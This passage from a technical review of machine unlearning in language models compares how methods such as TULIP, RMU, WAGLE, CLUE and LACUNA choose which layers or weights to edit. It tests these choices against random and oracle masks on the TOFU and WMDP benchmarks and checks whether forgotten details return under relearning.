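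TULIP restricts editing less than a narrow mask does, because its forget loss affects every layer up to the boundary. With a boundary at layer 20, it can change layers 1 to 20, whereas RMU would change only three layers. The boundary also marks where the answer can be read, which may be many layers above the weights that supplied it.

### How much does the choice of layer contribute?

TULIP introduced both a new loss and a new way of choosing layers, so Kim and colleagues ran tests to separate their effects. They first applied the new loss at the same layer for every token, trying different layers in turn. Forget quality peaked near the second-to-last layer but stayed below TULIP's. They then moved the loss a fixed number of layers above or below each token's estimated boundary, and the boundary itself gave the best result.

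They also kept the losses of four older methods and applied them at TULIP's layers. The results are for forgetting ten TOFU authors with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Loss | Original method, forget quality | Original method, utility | TULIP's layers, forget quality | TULIP's layers, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.088 | 0.942 | 0.394 | 0.937 |
| NPO | 0.394 | 0.859 | 0.545 | 0.945 |
| SimNPO | 0.003 | 0.875 | 0.112 | 0.940 |
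| Gradient difference | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.797 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.944 |

RMU gives the clearest comparison because it already acted on a single intermediate layer. Its forget quality rose considerably, and its utility hardly changed. For the other three, moving the loss from the output to an intermediate layer also keeps the forget gradient out of the upper layers, so a fixed intermediate layer might have produced much of their gain in utility. TULIP's own loss reached a forget quality of 0.997 at the same layers, so the new loss also made a large difference.

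All of these tests used a single random seed, the one on which Kim and colleagues had tuned each method, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Over three seeds, TULIP's forget quality averaged 0.89, and NPO's averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so NPO's gain of 0.15 from the new layers could easily be noise. Forget quality is also a p-value, so 0.394 and 0.545 both mean only that the test found no clear difference.

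The main comparison used three seeds and included LUNAR, an earlier method that shifts the model's activations on forget-set text towards those it has when it declines to answer. Kim and colleagues describe LUNAR as acting on the one layer that best produces such refusals, which may not be where the knowledge is. In their comparison, they chose LUNAR's layer by search, as they did for RMU. The table gives average forget quality.

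| Model | Authors to forget | TULIP | LUNAR | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

TULIP did best in five of the six cases, though its lead over RMU was small in the 3B model. It kept utility at 0.80 or higher in all six. Where LUNAR caused more forgetting, it left utility at 0.76, compared with 0.88 for TULIP.

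TULIP's forgetting was less robust to quantisation. With ten authors to forget in Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality stayed at 0.92 at 8 bits but fell to 0.30 at 4 bits, slightly below RMU and LUNAR. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ranjan and colleagues tested whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

On WMDP, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 42.7% to 26.7% and left MMLU almost unchanged at 58.5%. Biosecurity was harder to unlearn. The score fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, and MMLU fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. TULIP beat RMU on both subjects, but RMU did unusually badly in this comparison. It left the biosecurity score at 45.2%, compared with 29.2% for the same model in Fang and colleagues' main test.

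The retain set may be part of the reason, because it contained text close to the hazardous material. But Fang and colleagues also used closely related retain text in one test, and RMU still lowered the biosecurity score to 33.2% with a similar loss in MMLU. The choice of layers may explain some of the remaining gap. For RMU on WMDP, Kim and colleagues list a search range of layers 20 to 25 and steering strengths of 2 to 7. Those layers exclude RMU's default, layer 7, and Dang and colleagues had shown that a fixed steering strength can be too weak at later layers. The WMDP results therefore don't show that TULIP's choice of layers beats RMU's default.

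### Do the scores agree?

The four papers differ in how they checked their layers and in what a user still has to set:

| Method | Alternatives tested | Separate tuning for each alternative | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUDA | Five other groups of layers | Not reported | Number of candidates, window size, forgetting strength, gradient filter |
| ZeroUnlearn | None in the main experiments | Does not apply | How many high-scoring layers to edit |
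| Gradient ratio | First four layers, smaller and larger sets | Not reported | Threshold, starting number of layers, stopping criterion, step sizes |
| TULIP | Single layers across the model's depth | Not reported | Weight of the forget loss |

None of these comparisons included randomly chosen layers. TULIP comes closest to removing the search, because the only setting left to tune is the weight of the forget loss. But Kim and colleagues tuned that weight separately for every benchmark, model and forget set, trying values from as low as 0.0005 on one benchmark to as high as 2 on another.

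The scores also seem to favour different parts of the model. KUDA selected layers 6 to 9, while the gradient ratio favoured middle and late layers and did badly with the first four. A November 2025 method that re-inserts blocks of layers during unlearning ranks the blocks by "knowledge density" and leaves out the last layers. TULIP's loss worked best near the second-to-last layer when Kim and colleagues used the same layer for every token, but nearly the whole model could change in that test.

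Each of these choices could be right for a different loss. KUDA disturbs the residual stream so that later layers can't use it, which favours an early edit. The gradient-ratio method lowers the probability of the answer at the output, and editing a few late layers may be enough for that. If so, the scores indicate where a given method works well, which may have little to do with where the knowledge is stored.

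The models also differ, so the disagreement could partly reflect size or training. Fang, Lin, Kim and their colleagues all used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but none appears to have compared the layers they chose with those another score would select. Computing all the scores for one model and one forget set would show directly whether they agree, and would require no unlearning runs.

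## Do masks over individual weights and neurons beat random masks?

Carefully chosen masks have beaten random ones in a few tests on language models, mostly by small margins. The main results for several methods don't include a random mask, so their gains may come from freezing some of the weights, regardless of which ones. In a controlled test of one popular method on image classifiers, a random mask left as much of the forgotten material in the model as the method's own mask did.

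### How the rules choose weights

Most of these methods use gradients to measure how strongly each weight affects a loss, but they don't identify what the weight does in the computation. Only CLUE, described below, uses mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, because it intervenes on the model to find components that work together.

*SalUn* (2023), developed for image models, has the simplest rule for choosing weights. It computes the gradient of the forget-set loss once, in the original model, and selects every weight whose gradient magnitude exceeds a threshold. It then trains only those weights, using wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set.

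Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, also take the retain set into account. They ask how the forget loss would change if someone rescaled one weight and the rest of the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss low. This is a two-level optimisation problem:

- outer level: measure the change in L_forget(ε ⊙ θ*(ε))
- inner level: θ*(ε) is the θ that minimises L_retain(ε ⊙ θ)

Here ε holds one scaling factor for each weight. Solving this exactly for billions of weights is impractical, so Jia and colleagues keep only first-order terms and assume that the retain loss has the same curvature, γ, in every direction. The result is a closed-form score:

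score(i) ∝ θᵢ·fᵢ − (1/γ)·rᵢ·fᵢ

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for weight i. WAGLE frees the weights with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

WAGLE's ranking depends heavily on γ. Jia and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP, but 10⁴ for Harry Potter books. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and a weight of 0.02, the second term is larger than the first once the retain gradient exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁸. WAGLE then ranks weights mainly by the product of the forget and retain gradients, which favours weights that matter to both sets.

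MemFlex compares forget and retain gradients layer by layer, to separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. Kim and Han (2025), in *GRAIL*, do this for individual weights and for two subjects at once, private details and copyrighted text:

1. They replace the correct answers with random ones and average the resulting gradients over three replacements.
2. In each layer, they list the k% of weights with the largest gradients for each forget set and each retain set.
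3. They freeze weights that appear on both a forget list and a retain list (k = 10), and weights that appear on both retain lists (k = 20).
4. They train all the other weights to forget one kind of example and keep the other.

A small example shows how far these rules can disagree. Suppose a model has three weights and SalUn or WAGLE may free only one:

| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | SalUn score | WAGLE, small γ (product of gradients) | WAGLE, large γ (value × forget gradient) |
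|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

SalUn frees A, and so does WAGLE with a small γ. With a large γ, WAGLE frees B. If GRAIL lists the top two weights for each set, A is on both lists, so GRAIL freezes A and frees B and C.

To raise the forget loss by 0.12, A has to change by 0.02, which raises the retain loss by about 0.10. B has to change by 0.03, but this raises the retain loss by only 0.015. B is the better choice here, though there may be no weight like B when the knowledge is real.

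### Separating two circuits

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for a circuit for each set, meaning a small group of connected components that can reproduce the model's behaviour on that set. They call the components neurons, but each is a whole MLP or a matrix in an attention head, so the mask is much coarser than WAGLE's.

The method then expresses the circuits as logic. Some components form an AND gate, where the behaviour needs all of them, and others form an OR gate, where any one is enough. A solver looks for a combination of "keep" and "remove" labels, one per component, that breaks the forget circuit and preserves the retain circuit.

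Suppose the retained ability needs components B and C. If the unwanted knowledge needs both A and B, removing A is enough, and the solver can keep B and C. But if either A or B alone can supply the unwanted knowledge, both must be removed, and B is in conflict because the retained ability needs it. CLUE first trains the components it can safely remove, using only the forget loss. It then trains the conflicting components with both the forget and retain losses, whereas GRAIL would freeze weights that both sets share.

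DEL resets the critical weights and then retrains them, which erases their old values, while these methods only adjust the weights they choose. A random mask would be an especially useful control for DEL, since resetting any large group of weights is likely to make a model forget something.

### What the methods gained

The table compares each method with the same or a similar loss applied to all trainable weights. The MemFlex and GRAIL experiments used KnowUnDo, a dataset of private and copyrighted material to remove, paired with related material to keep.

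| Method | Model and task | Weights free to change | All weights | With the mask | Random mask in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGLE with NPO | Zephyr-7B, WMDP | About 90% | 31.3% on hazardous questions, 37.5% on MMLU | 29.7% and 50.3% | No, only on TOFU |
| MemFlex | Llama-2-7B-Chat, KnowUnDo | Selected layers | 83.6% average success | 88.6% | No |
| GRAIL | Llama-2-7B-Chat, KnowUnDo | At least 70% | 83.6% average success | 92.2% | No |
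| CLUE | Zephyr-7B, WMDP cybersecurity | 58% | 31.5% on hazardous questions, 36.8% on general tasks | 30.3% and 45.8% | No |

WAGLE's 90% comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of it with CLUE, whereas Jia and colleagues tuned the mask size separately for each task. GRAIL's 70% follows from its settings and refers to weights in LoRA adapters, the small added matrices that Kim and Han had used to teach the model the material.

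WAGLE's gain of almost 13 points on MMLU is large, but it is measured against NPO with every weight editable, which had badly damaged the model. RMU, editing its default three layers, had removed about as much hazardous biology knowledge from the same model while hardly lowering its MMLU score. Changing the loss function from NPO to RMU therefore preserved more general ability than adding WAGLE's mask to NPO.

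GRAIL's better retention may partly reflect weaker unlearning. It kept 85.3% of the private details it was supposed to keep, compared with 72.8% for MemFlex, but it removed 90.7% of the unwanted ones, compared with 94.4% for MemFlex. Freezing more weights of any kind could also make a model keep more and remove less.

CLUE's retention results depend heavily on which tasks are used to measure them. With a pronoun-resolution task as the retain set, accuracy on that task rose from 72.9% in the original model to 99.2%, so the model learned the task during unlearning, while accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 45.8%. In a test with a different retain set, letting the second training stage change every weight reduced accuracy on unrelated tasks by another 5.3 points. This is evidence that restricting the update helps, but a random mask might have helped as much.

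Jia and colleagues did run random masks on TOFU, where Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 20 authors. Forgetting and utility are averages of several measures.

| Loss | Weights free to change | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | All | 51.6% | 81.2% |
| Gradient difference | Random | 49.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE | 53.5% | 81.3% |
| NPO | All | 95.8% | 56.2% |
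| NPO | Random | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| NPO | WAGLE | 96.0% | 61.9% |

WAGLE beat the random mask on both forgetting and utility each time. With gradient difference, it led by four points in forgetting and by almost nothing in utility. With NPO, it led by nearly 20 points in utility, mostly because the random mask did much worse than no mask.

The 14-point loss of utility is surprising, because a random mask should mostly just slow unlearning, causing less forgetting and less damage. Optimisers such as AdamW complicate this expectation, but a loss that large suggests that something else differed between the runs, perhaps how well the step size suited each mask.

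The size of a mask also limits what it can achieve. If gradients follow a bell curve, the half of the weights with the largest gradients accounts for about 93% of the squared gradient, so an update to that half points in nearly the same direction as an update to the whole model. To change the trade-off substantially, a mask has to be much smaller or make good use of the retain gradient.

### A controlled test of SalUn

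Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size, a control that had been missing. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on photographs in 10 or 100 classes, then made it forget one class at a time using SalUn's mask, the random mask or no mask. They kept the starting model, loss, learning rate and amount of training the same in all three conditions. Each mask let half of the weights change.

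All three versions stopped recognising the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then tested whether the class was still recognisable from the model's internal features. They averaged the features of five images from the class and checked whether other images of it were closer to that average than to those of other classes. With 10 classes, the results were:

| Model | Forgotten images recovered |
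|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |

Habbati and colleagues used a statistical equivalence test to check whether differences were smaller than five percentage points, and all three versions passed. With 100 classes, the five-image test was too noisy to be conclusive, but linear probes recovered the class about equally well from all three versions.

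SalUn's masks were also not very specific to the class. Masks for different classes had an overlap of 0.40, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. The overlap between a class's mask and one computed from the retain set was also 0.40. Two random masks that each cover half of the weights would have an expected overlap of 0.33.

The paper's title attributes the equal results to gradient concentration. With 10 classes, the later layers accounted for about 92% of the squared forget gradient before any masking, so every mask mostly changed those layers. But Habbati and colleagues also froze the final block and the classifier, leaving only a quarter of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to 0–4%, and probes could detect the class, so gradient concentration can't be necessary for this kind of superficial forgetting. Location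 did affect the five-image test with 100 classes, where recovery was 59.0% after the early-layer edit and 25.5% after SalUn.

The numbers don't carry over directly to language models. A class of photographs is very different from a fact, ResNet-18 has no attention heads, and a transformer may distribute its gradients differently. The test also focused on whether the class could be recovered, while masks are usually used to protect everything else. But the need to compare against random masks does carry over. In language models, Lee and colleagues found that random value vectors did better than those picked by three selection methods.

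SalUn's mask may still help when there is no retain set. *AMUN* (2025), another study of image classifiers, added the mask to its own unlearning method and found an improvement in that case, probably because freezing weights partly replaces a retain loss. However, in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025), SalUn took about 55% longer than the unmasked baseline for two of the unlearning methods tested.

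### Do masks go stale?

All these masks describe the model before unlearning, but training can change which components matter. CLUE's results suggest this happens. With logic problems as the retain set, the share of components in conflict fell from 44% to 16% during unlearning on cybersecurity, and the share needed only for the forget set rose from 4% to 19%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied the problem directly. The team included all four of CLUE's developers. They measured how far a circuit moves during training by

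circuit distance = sum over all connections of |I_before − I_after|

where I is the change in the model's output when a researcher patches one connection. They tracked Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while training them on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. Connections in attention changed much more than those in MLPs. Circuits moved even when the model had answered every training example correctly at the start.

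They then trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, chosen either from the circuit or at random with the same mix of attention and MLP components. On arithmetic, both masks beat training the whole model, but the circuit mask had no clear advantage over the random one.

They also tested unlearning on two targets, hazardous biology and induction, with school-level science questions as the retained task. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" as "Dursley" after the name has already appeared.

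| Target | Weights free to change | Accuracy on target (lower is better) | Accuracy on retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 4.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit mask beat random components by only about two points on each measure for biology and by almost nothing for induction. Chen and colleagues explain this difference by the stability of MLPs, which they associate with factual knowledge. On their account, a circuit identified earlier still works for facts because the relevant components hardly change. Training with the circuit mask caused more forgetting and slightly less retention than training all the weights, so the two methods could lie on the same trade-off curve.

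Circuits seemed to change less during training when the mask was chosen using gradients. On arithmetic, the circuit distance was 1.31 with WAGLE's gradient-based mask and 1.55 with a version of CLUE that learns which connections to remove. The distance fell to 1.27 when CLUE instead estimated its circuits by attribution patching, which also uses gradients. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients give some indication of how training will change the model. However, accuracy on the retained task was 25% or 26% with all three masks, so a more stable circuit didn't mean better retention.

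To check their explanation, they trained the whole model, found its circuit, and then trained the original model again using that circuit as a mask. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the retained task, but it requires training the model twice, which removes much of the reason to use a mask.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit instead. They train the model very briefly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, and call the resulting change in the weights Δθ. They then extend that change by a factor K:

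future score ≈ current score + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

The score is an attribution-patching estimate of how much a component matters, and S is the rate at which that score changes as the weights change. Since the researchers can't know in advance how far training will go, they average the result over ten values of K. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on new tasks with 20% of its weights free to change.

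| How they chose the weights | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Scores from the original model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Scores after the brief training | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted scores | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Selecting weights by their scores in the original model did slightly worse than random selection on logic and 12 points better on arithmetic. Recomputing the scores after the brief training produced most of the further gain on arithmetic, and the prediction added the rest. All the strategies used the same learning rate, which probably suited some better than others. Accuracy was 15.7% when every weight was trained, which suggests that full training was poorly tuned.

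These experiments taught models new skills, so the relevant circuit was still forming when the researchers chose the mask. In unlearning, the model already has the knowledge to be removed, so a map of the original model is less likely to miss it. Prediction might be more useful for the retain set, by identifying components that other abilities will come to depend on as the model changes.

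## Would it help to know exactly where the knowledge is stored?

In the most careful test so far, knowing exactly which weights held a set of facts did not improve the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Knowing the location may make the forgetting harder to undo, but the main evidence for this comes from an experiment that changed both the loss and which weights were edited, so the choice of weights may not be the cause.

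In both experiments, the researchers planted the facts in chosen weights, as Chang and colleagues had done to test localisation methods. This gave them an oracle mask, one known to select the right weights. When an ordinary mask does no better than a random one, the selection method may have missed the right weights, or targeting the right weights may not help. An oracle mask rules out the first explanation. The two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions. Lee and colleagues presented their experiment at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, and Boglioni and colleagues released theirs, LACUNA, in July 2026.

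### Scoring a whole trade-off curve

Lee and colleagues scored each mask in two ways. One is based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete once the tester has supplied the rest. For each model they computed

forget strength = 1 − (average extraction strength on the forget set)

retain strength = average extraction strength on the retain set

To get a full curve from one unlearning run, they blended the weights of the original model, θ₀, with those of the unlearned model, θᵤ:

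(1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θᵤ

They moved a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and measured both strengths for each blend. The area under the resulting curve is the mask's score. A large area means the model lost most of the forget set before it lost much else. For each mask, they set the learning rate so that the fully unlearned model had a forget strength close to 1, which kept a mask from scoring well just by slowing unlearning down.

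The other measure is TOFU's forget quality at the blend where utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value. If utility starts at 0.60, this is the blend where utility is 0.57. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so they are negative, and closer to zero is better.

### Random value vectors did at least as well

Before planting anything, Lee and colleagues tested three existing selection methods on models that had learned TOFU in the ordinary way. They used NPO to make the models forget 20 authors, allowing only 10% of the value vectors to change. Activations picks the vectors that the target text activates most strongly, while MemFlex and WAGLE compare forget and retain gradients. The scores for random selection are averages over three draws.

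| Value vectors free to change | Llama-3.1-8B, area | Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality | OLMo2-7B, area | OLMo2-7B, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did best in every column. On Llama, their lead over WAGLE in area is smaller than the standard deviation between random draws (0.005), so the two are effectively tied. On OLMo2, the lead is 0.065 and the standard deviation is only 0.001.

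Random vectors needed a learning rate six times higher than the vectors chosen by Activations or WAGLE to bring forget strength close to 1, so those two methods had probably found vectors with an unusually strong influence on the forget set. But the same vectors must also have strongly influenced the retained answers, or the trade-off would have improved.

MemFlex and WAGLE were not designed to choose value vectors, so Lee and colleagues had to adapt them. To check whether the adaptation had put WAGLE at a disadvantage, they also ran it in its original form, leaving its top 80% of individual weights free to change. It again did slightly worse than a random 80%. This is a weak test, because a random 80% includes about 80% of the weights WAGLE chose. When they used 5% of the value vectors, and when they replaced NPO with RMU, WAGLE's advantage in area was marginal at best, and its forget quality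 was worse each time.

Jia and colleagues had found that WAGLE beat random masks on TOFU. One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues left out the retain loss. They argued that developers may not have the retain data, and that including the loss in their trials led to good retention but weaker forgetting. WAGLE's score assumes that the rest of the model readjusts to keep the retain loss low, which can hardly happen when training omits that loss.

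### The oracle test

To find out whether a perfect selection method would do better, Lee and colleagues planted the facts about the 20 authors:

1. They trained all the weights of a model on the other 180 authors. This model has never seen the 20 authors, so it is what ideal unlearning should reproduce.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the 20 authors.
3. They picked another 10% at random from the remaining vectors.
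4. They unlearned the 20 authors once with the planted vectors free (the oracle mask) and once with the other set free.

The second mask contains none of the planted vectors, so it is a harsher control than an ordinary random mask, which would include some by chance.

They repeated the test with five draws of vectors and four losses. Besides NPO and RMU, they used weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives the most weight to the tokens the model predicts most confidently, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer an "I don't know" answer to the original one. The table gives the areas.

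| Loss | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | p-value | OLMo2-7B, random | OLMo2-7B, oracle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 |

The oracle mask had the larger area in four of the eight comparisons and the better forget quality in five. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. The two masks never differed by more than 0.007 in average area, whereas changing the loss made a difference of up to 0.13 on Llama and 0.20 on OLMo2.

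A high p-value doesn't prove two masks are equally good, and five draws is a small sample. The gap was often larger in single draws than in the averages (0.018 against 0.007 for WGA on Llama), so the oracle mask helped in some draws and hurt in others. Still, if the oracle mask helped enough to justify searching for the right weights, it should have won more than about half of the comparisons.

The result also held outside TOFU. On invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, the area was 0.482 with the oracle mask and 0.473 with the other mask (p = 0.44).

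Neither mask came close to ideal forgetting at 95% utility. The best average forget quality was −8.6, which clearly fails TOFU's test. The experiment has no global update for comparison, so it can't show whether freezing 90% of the value vectors helped. Nobody retrained the unlearned models to see whether the facts came back.

### How the wrong vectors can do the job

All these losses act on the model's answers or on the residual stream, and neither shows which vectors the facts came from. Lee and colleagues therefore used a more direct target, training the free vectors so that every MLP's output matched its output in the model that had never seen the 20 authors. The vectors outside the planted set could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted ones.

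The formula for the MLP explains how this is possible. Suppose planting moved each planted vector vᵢ by δᵢ. For an input x, the output shifted by the sum of cᵢ(x)·δᵢ. Other vectors can cancel the shift if they move by amounts εⱼ such that

sum of cⱼ(x)·εⱼ = −(sum of cᵢ(x)·δᵢ)

for every x in the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the value vectors is about 1,430 per layer. As long as their coefficients vary enough from token to token, they can satisfy this equation exactly at about 1,430 token positions, and approximately at many more.

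But cancelling a change for one input doesn't necessarily undo it for others. Suppose an input from the forget set has a coefficient of 2 on a planted vector and 1 on another vector. Planting moved the first vector by δ, which shifted the output by 2δ, and moving the second vector by −2δ cancels that shift. If a retained input has a coefficient of 0.5 on both vectors, its output shifts by 0.5δ from the planting and by −δ from the cancellation, so it ends up 0.5δ away from where it started. Moving the planted vector back by δ would have restored both outputs.

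The oracle mask makes this exact reversal possible, but ordinary unlearning losses don't require it. They fall with any change that makes the answers less likely, so training can move the planted vectors somewhere new instead of back to their original values. That is probably why the right location helped so little. Further training might also undo a cancellation, as it might undo an edit that overrides a fact from another layer, and the trade-off curves don't measure that risk.

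### Personal details in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues designed LACUNA partly to test that risk. They gave two open models, with one and seven billion parameters, the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers of invented people. They divided the people into groups and gave each group its own mask, which covered 5% of the weights, chosen individually at random with no overlap between groups.

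They then continued pretraining. Text about a person could change only the weights in that person's mask, and they mixed in neutral text so that every weight received the same number of training steps. Masks of 1% and 2% were too small for the models to memorise the details reliably.

As a result, the details to forget and those to keep were stored in different weights. Boglioni and colleagues also chose different kinds of details for each, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep, because some methods had trouble separating details of the same kind in early trials. Both choices make it easier to protect the retain set than on TOFU, where a model has to forget some authors and remember others.

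### Did unlearning change the planted weights?

LACUNA adds a measure called localisation precision, which compares the weights that unlearning changed with the weights that hold the knowledge. Every weight gets a score s, and

localisation precision = P(s of a random planted weight > s of a random other weight)

with ties counting as half. A method that changes planted weights more than all others scores 1, and a method that changes weights without regard to the planting scores 0.5.

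The simplest choice for s is the distance that the weight moved during unlearning. Another choice is the share of the planted change that unlearning undid:

s = (|w_planted − w_before| − |w_after − w_before|) / |w_planted − w_before|

where w_before, w_planted and w_after are the weight's values before planting, after planting and after unlearning. If planting moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and unlearning moved it back to 0.11, s is 0.75. If unlearning moved it on to 0.18, s is −1, even though it moved further. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such scores and reported the most favourable one for each method.

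The methods tested included SimNPO with all weights free to change, MemFlex, and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT that adds a safeguard for facts it should preserve. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had a localisation precision of 0.515, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit were at chance. The oracle method, which could change only the planted weights, scored 0.915. It may have missed a perfect score because some planted weights barely moved. If 17% of them had not moved at all, the score would be 0.915.

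The low scores are partly due to the experiment's design. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in five layers, and each of those matrices contains about the same share of planted weights as the rest of the model. No method that selects layers or modules could score much above 0.5 when the planted weights are spread so evenly. Knowledge from ordinary training might be more clustered, which would make it easier for such methods to locate.

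High localisation precision also doesn't guarantee a better trade-off. If every free vector moved in Lee and colleagues' oracle test, the oracle mask would score 1 on distance and the mask that missed all the planted vectors would score about 0.44, yet the two masks produced practically the same curves.

### What came back after retraining

On direct questions, LACUNA's oracle method removed the email addresses most completely, though SimNPO came fairly close on the smaller model. The oracle method also preserved the other people's details and reduced general ability only a little. SimNPO preserved those details just as well in most cases but reduced general ability more, especially in the larger model, whose MMLU score fell by at least 25 points.

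After Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details, the models unlearned with the oracle method leaked the fewest email addresses. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and those unlearned with MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO held up to retraining as well as the oracle method did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

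When profiles leaked after SimNPO and also after the oracle method, the two sets mostly belonged to the same people. The numbers are small, but some details may be hard to erase, whichever weights one edits.

### The control that LACUNA lacks

Only the oracle method uses gradient difference as its loss. To show that the mask explains its better results, one would need to run gradient difference with all the weights trainable, and again with only a random 5% trainable. LACUNA's comparison includes neither run. SimNPO's weaker results could come from its mask, its loss or its tuning.

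*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides some indirect evidence on the missing run. It used gradient difference without a mask, along with RMU and another standard method, to make models forget Korean or arithmetic, and further training quickly restored the skills. If gradient difference's forgetting is just as easy to reverse for email addresses, the oracle mask probably did make LACUNA's forgetting last longer. But a language is a very different target from a list of addresses, so this is only weak evidence.

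The models had also forgotten different amounts before the relearning test began. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that such differences make the amount of recovery hard to interpret. Before the attack, SimNPO had left more of the email addresses in place than the oracle method. For phone and licence numbers, where the two methods resisted relearning equally well, SimNPO had removed nearly as much as the oracle method or more. So the oracle method's advantage on email addresses may be at least partly due to having removed more of them before the attack.

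This can't be the whole explanation, because in the larger model MemFlex matched the oracle method on direct questions about email addresses but still leaked some addresses afterwards. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with the problem by saving a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each one, and comparing checkpoints that had forgotten the same amount.

Boglioni and colleagues released their models, data and masks, so another researcher could settle the question with fairly little work. The researcher would run three versions of gradient difference, updating only the planted weights, only an equally large set of wrong weights, or all the weights. They would tune each version separately, then attack checkpoints that had forgotten the same amount.

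### Why the two experiments disagree

The two teams planted knowledge differently, compared the oracle mask with different things and measured different outcomes:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that hold the forget set | 10% of value vectors | 5% of individual weights |
| Weights that hold the retain set | All weights, including the planted vectors | A separate 5% |
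| Comparison for the oracle mask | Same loss, equally large mask in the wrong place | Other losses, with other masks or none |
| Outcome | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and recovery |

The second row may matter most. Lee and colleagues used a retain weight of 2 when they planted the knowledge about the 20 authors, so the planted vectors apparently also learned to preserve the answers about the other 180. Freezing everything else therefore could not fully protect those answers. In LACUNA, by contrast, the oracle mask froze all the weights assigned to the retained profiles.

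*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with other knowledge. LACUNA's design sets both at once, so its oracle method had the right location and a target that was unusually easy to separate. Good retention with the oracle method could be due as much to that separation as to the mask.

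The results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. For facts planted in value vectors, the oracle test is good evidence that a correct mask does not improve the trade-off as judged by the model's answers, but it provides no evidence about recovery. LACUNA shows that when a developer knows which weights hold the target, and has stored the retained details elsewhere, training with a simple loss is enough to remove the target and keep it removed under a fairly mild attack. It doesn't show that a wrong mask of the same size would have failed.

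Guo and colleagues' relearning results for naturally learned facts leave the same gap, since edits to random components resisted relearning about as well as edits to the lookup MLPs.

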